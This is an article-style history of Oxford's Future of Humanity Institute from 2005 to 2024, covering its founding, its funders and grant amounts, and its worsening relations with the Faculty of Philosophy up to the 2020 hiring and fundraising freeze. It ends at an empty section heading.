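# The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford: its founding, funding and closure, 2005 to 2024

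## The founding of the institute with James Martin's money, 2005 to 2010

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of the human species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding and led it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. At its largest, just before the 2020 pandemic, it had around 40 staff.

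Two long accounts cover the early period, and both rely on people who worked at the institute. Anders Sandberg (2024), who was on the staff for 18 years, warns in his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that his history "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The journalist Tom Ough (2025) interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff for *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, and Bostrom hosts the book's chapter about the institute on his website.

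Much of FHI's work concerned existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses most of its long-term potential. A catastrophe that left survivors but ruled out any recovery would count. Bostrom had been writing about such risks since 2001. Several of FHI's people were also involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, one of the first researchers Bostrom chose, met a graduate student called Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill) in 2009, and they started a charity whose members give a tenth of their earnings to causes they judge effective. Donors from the movement later became very important to FHI, but the movement began too late to play any part in the institute's founding.

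### How Bostrom reached James Martin

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He was also a prominent transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to improve human biology and radically lengthen human life, and he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Few academic funders were interested in this. According to Sandberg, they prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and FHI had none of these at the start.

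James Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and later worked for IBM. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), he made his first million by travelling the world in 1977 and lecturing executives on the coming computer revolution. His book *The Wired Society* forecast much of what the internet later became. He thought university researchers had grown too specialised, and he wanted to fund work on the large problems of the century. Bostrom had already come across him, and Martin produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared.

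Bostrom learned from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund future-minded research at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. Savulescu's own programme on the ethics of the biosciences also received money from the gift, through Martin's school, from 2005 to 2012, the same years as FHI.

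A livelier version circulated inside FHI. In it, the university seated Martin beside Bostrom at a donor dinner, Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism, and Martin was, in the words of one long-serving member of FHI, "blown away". Ough tells this as lore. Bostrom told him that there was no single turning point and can no longer recall which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013, so the anecdote will probably remain second-hand. The two men may well have got on over dinner. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice on the European Commission's research news service, reports that nearly all the new institutes were funded on the strength of project outlines with defined objectives, so there was presumably a written proposal as well.

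Some outsiders thought Martin had created FHI. The Lifeboat Foundation (2007), a group concerned with technological catastrophe, gave him an award for the achievements of "his Future of Humanity Institute". That overstates his role, since the idea and direction were Bostrom's. But *James Martin's death* (2013), a tribute on the forum LessWrong by someone who had met Martin, says of his funding that "without him, there would have been no FHI."

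### The gift, and how little of it went to FHI

In June 2005 Martin gave Oxford £60 million, or about $100 million (Guinnessy 2005, *Oxford tackles the future*). The money created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research across the university. The university invested the money as an endowment to give the School roughly £3 million a year to spend in perpetuity, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*.

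Some sources give larger figures, which combine the first gift with later ones. Ough puts the benefaction at more than £70 million, but reports from 2005 agree that the founding gift was £60 million, so his figure is better read as a later total. In March 2009 Martin promised another $50 million if other donors matched it, and within about a year they had. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, converts the second gift to £32.6 million. That would bring the two gifts to more than £90 million, which is hard to reconcile with Ough's figure even as a total. After Martin's death, the Los Angeles Times put the total since 2005 at more than $150 million.

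FHI received a small part of this. According to Sandberg, it got £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, from a first multi-year grant and its extensions. That averages around £200,000 a year, or about 6 or 7 per cent of the endowment's annual yield.

The School treated FHI much like its other early programmes. *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's ten-year report, lists ten programmes that it funded from 2005, including groups on ageing, migration, infectious disease and the future of the mind. Over its first decade the School raised and invested £50 million in research by 45 teams, or about £1.1 million a team, and FHI's grant was slightly above that average. All but one of the institutes started with a three-year term, as FHI did, and FHI had no promise that it would continue beyond it.

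### Money from the School, a home in the Faculty

On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute appeared as part of Martin's school. An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that the School was then "a virtual school in a way", without a central physical base. It had a director, a small staff and some fellows at its centre, but its research institutes had to be based elsewhere in the university. FHI was based in the Faculty of Philosophy.

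The School gave FHI money and advocated for it. Sandberg writes that Martin spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research. Within the School, FHI's job was to scan the horizon for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes dealt with narrower ones. Ian Goldin, the School's director, pressed all the institutes to answer the "so what?" question, meaning how their research could change anything. If an institute had a good answer, the School would pay for policy work abroad.

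The Faculty had an administrative role, which gave it a say in who worked at FHI. Faculty staff assessed Sandberg, for example, when he came to Oxford for interview in July 2005. He explained some neuroscience and mentioned that he could design websites, and he started in January 2006. In his report he recalls that academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels in these years, and that the institute therefore had to favour candidates whose work they could understand. FHI's grants, at least in later years, went into an account within the Faculty.

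According to Oxford's *Ideas into Action*, a Management Committee ran the School's strategy, supervised its research funding and held its programmes to account for their academic quality. Its members were the heads of the university's four divisions, a further representative of the chair's division, the Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and the School's director. Philosophy was therefore represented through the Humanities Division, but the Faculty of Philosophy had no seat of its own. A reporting chart from the University of Oxford (2024), which postdates the founding by almost two decades, shows the ordinary academic hierarchy of divisional boards, faculty boards and departments, as well as a separate committee that reviews donations and research funding. More than 80 committees report to the university's Council, directly or through another committee.

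The School's rules cover research money and academic results, but not who decides on posts and contracts when an institute answers to the School for its grant and to a faculty for its staff. In practice the Faculty had that power. It was also the more durable partner, since the School's support ran for fixed terms. The Oxford Martin School's page on FHI, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the end of direct funding to 2012. Its later announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), gives 2015, perhaps because it counts a second grant. Either way, within about a decade of its founding FHI had lost both its patron and his school's money, and it still depended on the Faculty, with which it later quarrelled, to hire anyone.

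### The first programme and the first staff

Bostrom's plans in 2005 were very large for an institute with so little money. FHI, the first web page declared, would become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". The page listed four research programmes:

- global catastrophic risks, including how probable they are and whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce them;
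- maximising human potential through science, medicine and technology, for example in cognition, mood and healthy lifespan;
- the ethics of human enhancement and public attitudes to it;
- the impacts of future technologies, such as molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence, on the human future.

Half the list was about improving human beings. Artificial intelligence, which later became the institute's best-known subject, appeared in a single question under the last heading.

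Bostrom had three salaried researchers to help him carry this out. He told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work where no clear method yet existed. He could offer them freedom from teaching, but only temporary contracts. They worked in Littlegate House on St Ebbe's Street, which housed a number of small university centres, and shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The Uehiro Centre, founded in 2003, took a broad enough view of practical ethics to include FHI's more futuristic questions. Sandberg says FHI incubated "inside and alongside" it for a long time.

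The two centres also shared FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. It examined the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford team handled the part on cognitive enhancement, which covers drugs, devices and other means of improving memory, attention or reasoning. According to Sandberg, FHI would produce the "deliverables" that the grant required and use the protection it gave to pursue the questions its members cared about more.

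### What the shortage of money did to the research

Sandberg calls these years "funding-constrained" and says that FHI sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills and to fit in with the academics around it. By his count, FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, with 32 more in preparation, plus 43 articles and book chapters and five books. That is a surprisingly large amount for four salaried people, even allowing for unpaid associates and work begun elsewhere. Sandberg concedes that a fair part of it may have been done more for the grants than for the mission, and that this caused some worry about a lack of focus.

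Bostrom gave the same explanation at the time, in a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes in a footnote. He blamed much of the scatter on a lack of unrestricted funds, which a recipient may spend on any of its work, and of guaranteed future funding. Without enough private donors, he wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which brought work less relevant to the problems FHI wanted to address. The comment dates from 2011 or earlier, since readers were quoting it beneath Kaj_Sotala's post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (September 2011).

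Bostrom's remark was partly an appeal for donations, since he added that it would be unfortunate if private funders held the less relevant work against FHI. Sandberg tells the same story in his report, which he wrote when he had nothing left to raise money for, and that makes it easier to believe. ENHANCE is still an imperfect example of money diverting FHI from its priorities, because enhancement filled two of the four programmes on the founding page before any European grant arrived. The European money probably changed the balance of FHI's work and kept enhancement prominent for longer than Bostrom's own ranking of problems would have.

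FHI also held a workshop in 2007 on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a mind onto a computer. In 2008 it ran a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book with that title. By 2010 the work on cognitive enhancement was coming to an end. Sandberg writes that academic and public interest in the subject was still strong, but that its likely effect over the coming years looked minor compared with catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. The institute was still small. *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a post written some time after September 2011, reported that the full-time research team had grown to seven, the largest it had ever been.

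## Who paid for the institute, 2011 to 2021

In the early 2010s, most of FHI's money came from two project grants, one from James Martin's school and one from an insurance company. It then received a smaller award that included money from Elon Musk, which journalists were still mentioning when the institute closed. By 2018 its largest donor was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a US grantmaker that gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

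### Two projects and almost no reserves

FHI won its second grant from the Oxford Martin School in 2011. The money paid for the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed from the same offices as FHI. Sandberg puts the grant at £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, with another £225,000 from a private donor.

The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* dates the programme's grant from 2011 to 2015. The programme was effectively part of the institute, so this grant probably explains why the School gives 2015 as an end date as well as 2012.

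Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), paid £0.9 million for the other project between 2013 and 2016. Insurers used the same imperfect mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could create a systemic risk like the one behind the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The project produced a scoring system for such risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

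Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at FHI, interviewed its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, about the institute's funding. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014) records a budget of about £700,000 a year and a staff of 12. More than 80 per cent of the budget came from two large projects, presumably the School's and Amlin's. One, which also paid Bostrom's salary, would end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grants after that.

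FHI had reserves of about £100,000, less than two months' spending. It had recently drawn on them to keep two researchers who were between grants. A researcher cost at least £55,000 a year, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of the administration. About 18 months earlier, FHI had advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but could afford only one.

According to the interview, Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, whose fellowship was funded by a gift from Alexander Tamas, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The other researchers could largely do so, but under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders. So academic funders did pull FHI away from its priorities, as Bostrom complained, though less than in its first years.

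Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60 per cent from the School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, who gave £760,000 before 2016. This split seems to cover only the funders he lists beside it. The School's two grants add up to £2.5 million, which is 60 per cent of the total of about £4.2 million from the School, Amlin and the private donors. The School's true share must have been lower, because that total excludes the European money behind ENHANCE, a Leverhulme Trust grant on population ethics that FHI had won by April 2014, and the award that included Musk's money.

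### What Elon Musk paid for

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence, came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Musk and others recommended it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit separate from FHI, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and afterwards Musk announced a gift of $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI then invited proposals and chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants.

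Only two donors paid for this first round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million from the outset. Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell had helped to create, added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals. Musk therefore supplied about five-sixths of the money.

The largest award went to Bostrom. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists it as $1.5 million for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", which was to study AI policy. The project was joint with FHI's sister centre at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose notice *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) confirms that the two centres would receive the money together.

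Neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy attributes the joint centre's funding to one donor. Musk must have paid at least $314,000 of it, because Open Philanthropy gave only $1,186,000 in total. His share was probably much larger. If it was in proportion to the two gifts, it was about $1.25 million. In a review written about a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the bar for funding before it contributed. It did not name them, but the centre's award was larger than Open Philanthropy's entire contribution, so the centre can hardly have been one of the eight.

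Sandberg writes that FHI researchers received $1.8 million in this round, which is too high if it means money for Oxford alone. Besides the grant for the joint centre, FLI recommended $227,212 for a project on teaching AI systems human preferences (Kumar, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, 2016). Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists $119,670 for Owen Cotton-Barratt at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, but Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) counts the award as FHI's. The three awards add up to $1,846,882, so Sandberg's figure seems to include Cambridge's share of the joint centre's grant. Neither centre's announcement states how that grant was divided.

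More of Musk's money may have reached FHI later, because FLI held back $4 million of his gift for future grant rounds. On his CV, Evans (2020) lists another FLI grant of $225,000 for 2018 to 2021, which he shared with a collaborator. He does not say where FLI got the money or whether FHI held it.

Press coverage mostly simplified this funding history. The headline of the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) credits Musk alone, though the text names both donors. When FHI closed in 2024, the Oxford Times said it had previously received funding from Musk, and 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* also named him as a funder. Musk did fund FHI, but indirectly. He gave to FLI, which picked the projects by competition, and all three awards together were less than a tenth of what Open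 Philanthropy later awarded FHI. The money still had a lasting effect. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, the main research programme to grow out of the joint centre was the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which became FHI's largest team.

### Academic grants and private pledges

FHI continued to apply for academic grants. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty, where the precautionary principle gives poor guidance. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave £10 million for a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre was based at Cambridge, and FHI was one of several partners (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015).

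The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported in its 2016 annual review that it had won part of the Leverhulme grant and raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year. One donor, Luke Ding, offered to pay Will MacAskill's full salary for five years, and Hilary Greaves's for four if FHI could not find the money elsewhere. FHI grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people including research associates.

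### Open Philanthropy's reasons and doubts

In 2016, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI, $115,652 to help hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist who had worked on the UN's Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2017 it added £1,620,452, or just under $2 million, as general support. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the reasons for both grants. FHI staff reviewed the text before publication.

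Much of the case for the grant was about Bostrom. Beckstead, who had moved to Open Philanthropy and investigated the grant, thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date and hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output. He also liked the breadth of FHI's researchers and their sympathy with effective altruism, and valued its technical work with Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI.

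Open Philanthropy's reservations were unusually frank, given that FHI had read the document. A substantial part of FHI's most influential work seemed to come from Bostrom, whose own work was already funded, so more money might bring much less than a proportional gain. He gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, and they got little attention from anyone else acting as a principal investigator, the senior scientist who normally supervises a research group. Open Philanthropy suspected that with more guidance they would choose better projects or do them better, though it acknowledged that Bostrom's way of dividing his attention was deliberate and perhaps reasonable. FHI also had little experience of policy work. Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could damage its credibility or cause it to miss important points, but Open Philanthropy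 hoped that recent hires would help with this.

FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into its unrestricted reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. This would raise the reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. FHI spent about £1 million a year, so it would be able to operate without income for about 16 months instead of 4. The main benefit was in hiring. Academic grants are large, irregular and hard to predict, but with over a year's money in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, and could promise to cover a salary between two grants. If FHI grew to spend £2 million a year, the same reserves would last 8 months.

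### The award of 2018

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger package, worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. The university announced it that October as a gift of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. About £6 million was committed up front, and the rest depended on hiring. Bostrom welcomed the gift as support for humanity's wisdom, which he said lagged behind its technology.

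Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists the largest parts of the package as the Research Scholars Programme, biosecurity researchers and GovAI. The Research Scholars Programme, led by Cotton-Barratt, was a training programme that gave young researchers two years at FHI. Much of the money would therefore bring in junior people, and a year earlier Open Philanthropy had thought that this group had too little supervision. But Cotton-Barratt led the scholars and Allan Dafoe led GovAI, so both groups depended less on Bostrom's time.

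The headline figure was a maximum, and Open Philanthropy committed about 70 per cent of it. It lists $12,250,810 as committed, after revisions that ended in January 2021. The full package would have been worth some $17.5 million at about $1.30 to the pound, roughly the rate in mid-2018. Nearly all of the committed money was in place by September 2019, when Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, listed $12,066,810.

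Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent, and he blames the Faculty, which had limited administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring from 2020. He gives no amount, and it is unclear whether he means money that FHI had received but could not use or the conditional part that Open Philanthropy never released. The stalled commitments fit his account, although Open Philanthropy also made separate grants for students and scholars in 2020 that may have replaced some of the additions. The terms gave the Faculty considerable power over the gift, probably without anyone intending it, because FHI had to hire people to claim the later money and could hire them only through the Faculty.

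### What the grants add up to

Open Philanthropy kept giving during the freeze. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020, and its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records another $1,586,224 that May. In 2021 it gave a further $3,121,861 for early-career researchers through the university. That November it gave $400,000 for administration and operations, this time through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that houses effective altruism projects. There was also $30,000 for a survey of economists, which Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey* dates to August 2021.

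The table lists FHI's main funding from 2011 onwards. Some of the sums went to partners as well.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2015 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | Impacts of Future Technology programme; Sandberg dates the money to 2012 to 2014 | Sandberg; Oxford Martin School |
| 2012 to 2014 | Private donor | £225,000 | Supplement to that programme | Sandberg |
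| 2013 to 2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Research on systemic risk in insurance | Sandberg |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £760,000 | Gifts from a small number of people | Sandberg |
| By April 2014 | Leverhulme Trust | Not stated | Population ethics; salaries for Toby Ord, part of Greaves's time and a new researcher | Beckstead |
| July 2015 | FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | $1.85m | Three projects; includes Cambridge's share of the joint centre | Future of Life Institute; Kumar |
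| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Part of £10m | Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based in Cambridge | Oxford Martin School |
| By March 2017 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty | Sandberg |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $115,652 | Biosecurity post | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $1,995,425 | General support, mostly for reserves | Open Philanthropy |
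| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $12,250,810 | Committed part of up to £13.4m; the rest conditional on hiring | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $939,263 | Doctoral students | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3,121,861 | Early-career researchers, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
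| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $30,000 | Survey of economists | Longterm Wiki |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | Administration, through Effective Ventures | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy awarded eight grants totalling $20,439,235, but FHI spent less than that if Sandberg is right about the 2018 money. Most of the 2017 grant was meant to be held in reserve, and the two-year grant of 2021 began during the freeze. The total also leaves out indirect help. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records £1.5 million to Effective Ventures in December 2022 for the Oxford offices that FHI shared with several other organisations.

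### Donors who agree with the people they fund

If a few like-minded donors pay for most of a young field, they can largely decide which ideas get staff and time, and researchers who disagree have few other funders to ask. FHI's funding gives some grounds for this worry. Beckstead went from FHI to Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants to FHI. Dewey helped FLI run the 2015 competition while he was a research fellow at FHI, and later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

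GiveWell disclosed many of these ties in a 2015 write-up. Five of the applicants in FLI's round had worked for FHI or been associated with it, and Beckstead was still an FHI research associate when he took part in the decision to contribute. Open Philanthropy later published a version of the write-up on its own site without the disclosures. Its 2017 write-up on FHI relies heavily on Beckstead's opinion of Bostrom but does not mention that Beckstead had worked there.

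Three funders that had given to FHI also supported other groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to help launch the centre, and its other funders were FLI and the Leverhulme Trust.

Some overlap was probably unavoidable when so few people worked on these questions, and Open Philanthropy published its doubts about FHI, which does not look like favouritism. In FHI's defence, Sandberg writes that "generous and unrestricted funding" from a foundation aligned with its mission let researchers expand in the directions they thought would matter most. That is convincing compared with the years of ENHANCE and Amlin, but it does not fully answer the worry, because a donor who already agrees with an institute has little need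 to restrict it. Open Philanthropy also tied the 2018 award to particular fields and made much of it conditional on hiring. The large grant that best fits Sandberg's description is the general support of 2017, and FHI planned to put more than half of that into reserves.

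## The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy, 2018 to 2022

By 2019 FHI had more money than it could readily spend, but its relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring, were poor and getting worse. A freeze on hiring and fundraising followed in 2020, and by the middle of 2022 the institute had shrunk to its size of five years earlier. Almost all the evidence about the quarrel comes from FHI's former staff, who disagree about how much the institute was to blame.

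### A research institute in a philosophy faculty

At its peak, FHI had about 40 staff, far more of them from other disciplines than from philosophy. It was still smaller than the Faculty by headcount, although Ough's magazine article on this period, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, says it had become larger. In the University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, part of its submission to the 2021 national research assessment, the Faculty reported a core of 55 professors and associate professors and more than 150 philosophers in all, against 34 people at FHI. But FHI was easily the Faculty's largest research centre. It brought in £8.2 million of research income over the assessment period, while the Faculty as a whole won a little over £27 million of external research funding.

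FHI and the Faculty also measured success differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals. At FHI, he said, "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world." As donors attached fewer conditions to their money, FHI had less reason to produce the kind of paper the Faculty valued.

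The institute hired people on two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at the university was practically impossible, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. FHI offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of its hires. Commenting on Sandberg's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that mid-career academics will rarely give up a permanent post for a short contract, especially if they have families.

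Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty had "a very different cultural mindset", in which a specialist in ancient philosophy retires after 40 years and another takes the post. This somewhat exaggerates how little the Faculty changed. Since 2014 it had built up feminist philosophy as a major new area and opened two more research centres, the Global Priorities Institute in 2018 and the Institute for Ethics in AI in 2020. But it planned its growth carefully. According to the University of Oxford submission, the Faculty Board had to be sure that it could pay for and support any new activity, and the Faculty found office space before it let its centres expand. As FHI grew, it fitted more desks into Littlegate House.

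### Grants and posts that got stuck

The best-known complaint comes from Carrick Flynn, who joined FHI as a volunteer and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as carrickflynn. He says he needed 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's staff jokingly made the number a unit of work, "the Oxford". Flynn handled the grant himself, so the number is probably about right. But he does not explain what held the money up, and it is hard to say how much of the delay the Faculty caused.

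A more serious case involved a Covid-19 forecasting project that Jan Kulveit led at FHI during the first wave. According to Sandberg, it reached 10,000 users a day and supplied tailored analysis to officials in several governments. Kulveit wanted to expand it into medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened. Accepting the money proved too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

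Kulveit told Ough that this was frustrating, because he thought his team had the best forecasters. He blamed academia for processing grants too slowly for a crisis, which could have caused the same problem at many universities. The timing also suggests that the cause was ordinary procedure rather than the freeze, which Ough says began only in late 2020.

Sandberg writes that FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy. He adds that the demand for a conventional academic background sometimes prevented FHI in practice from hiring people from under-represented groups. Philosophers are not well placed to judge a senior biologist, which may explain some of the Faculty's caution. However, the Faculty did appoint a senior computer scientist to its Institute for Ethics in AI and shared one of that institute's philosophy posts with the Department of Computer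 Science, so such appointments were evidently possible when the Faculty had planned them itself.

Speed mattered too. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI once lost a new recruit because the Faculty moved so slowly.

### The case against FHI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years from 2011 and managed it for part of that time, puts much of the blame on the institute. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that during his time "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought most of these fights had little to do with FHI's intellectual independence.

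Ó hÉigeartaigh's main example dates from his arrival, when FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, though sometimes it had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had made a lot of extra work for the administrator, who afterwards regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines.

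In the discussion beneath Sandberg's report, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship was probably the largest single cause of how things ended. He also disliked that FHI praised its administrators for working extreme hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary. However, he had left several years before the freeze, and he accepts that by then the frustration on both sides may have been too deep for his methods to work.

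Flynn also dealt with the Faculty, for three and a half years, but he divided the blame differently. "FHI died because Oxford killed it," he wrote. But he urged other readers to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously, and credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with keeping FHI alive by carefully managing its relations with the Faculty.

The known rule breaches were small. According to Ough, the university criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Once, FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. None of this would justify stopping an institute from hiring, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of an institute that kept making work for other people.

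Bostrom spent little time on the Faculty. He closely guarded his hours of concentration. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles over five years and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made several serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and partly failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew.

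In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, describes the tone as gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was disinclined to put effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Open Philanthropy had raised a related worry in 2017, noting that Bostrom gave junior researchers little guidance.

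Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which was already in force. But the Faculty now knew that one of FHI's most senior people held Bostrom partly responsible for the bad relations.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI's work, was harsher, telling Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and carried on despite signs that things were going wrong. She thought stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that has to deal with politics.

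### The freeze

The accounts agree that the freeze covered both hiring and fundraising, but they differ on who imposed it. The Future of Humanity Institute, in its closing statement, and Sandberg, in his report, both write that the Faculty imposed it in 2020. Ough writes that the university froze FHI's hiring in late 2020, which prevented it from taking on new staff or research scholars, and that there were several other measures, including a fundraising freeze. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that these measures were meant to throttle FHI's work.

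Both versions could be loosely true, because the Faculty is part of the university. Sandberg's is more likely to be exact, because the Faculty Board decided where to make appointments, but senior university officials may have approved or requested the freeze.

Ough reports that FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception to the hiring freeze, though he does not list the posts it filled this way. The fundraising freeze must also have had exceptions, unless the university had agreed beforehand to Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for early-career researchers. FHI still had a large part of the 2018 award to spend, so the hiring freeze probably harmed it more than the fundraising freeze did.

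No Faculty minutes or freedom-of-information releases that explain the freeze appear to be public. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with a general statement about reviewing its research structures. The university's statement in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, thanks the researchers but also gives no reasons. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Chappell called a freeze on fundraising "extremely unusual" and hoped to learn the reasons for what he saw as hostility. An anonymous commenter replied that one could equally ask what problems at FHI had driven the Faculty to such a step, and why nobody had resolved them in the following years.

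The Faculty's limited administrative capacity, which Sandberg mentions, is the best clue to why it restricted FHI. In the University of Oxford submission, the Faculty stressed the need for enough administrative staff while its research centres were growing so fast. It had also just opened the Institute for Ethics in AI, in September 2020, and was planning more appointments there. An overstretched office might well have restricted the centre that gave it the most trouble. This is an inference, though, and it does not explain why the Faculty would also limit FHI's fundraising. In the same submission, the Faculty wrote warmly of FHI and expected it to build closer links with computer science, international relations and the biosciences.

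In 2019, some of FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. A veteran of FHI told Ough that many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. The freeze still came as a shock, according to Ough, and the document seems to have had little effect.

### The chair and the vice-chancellor

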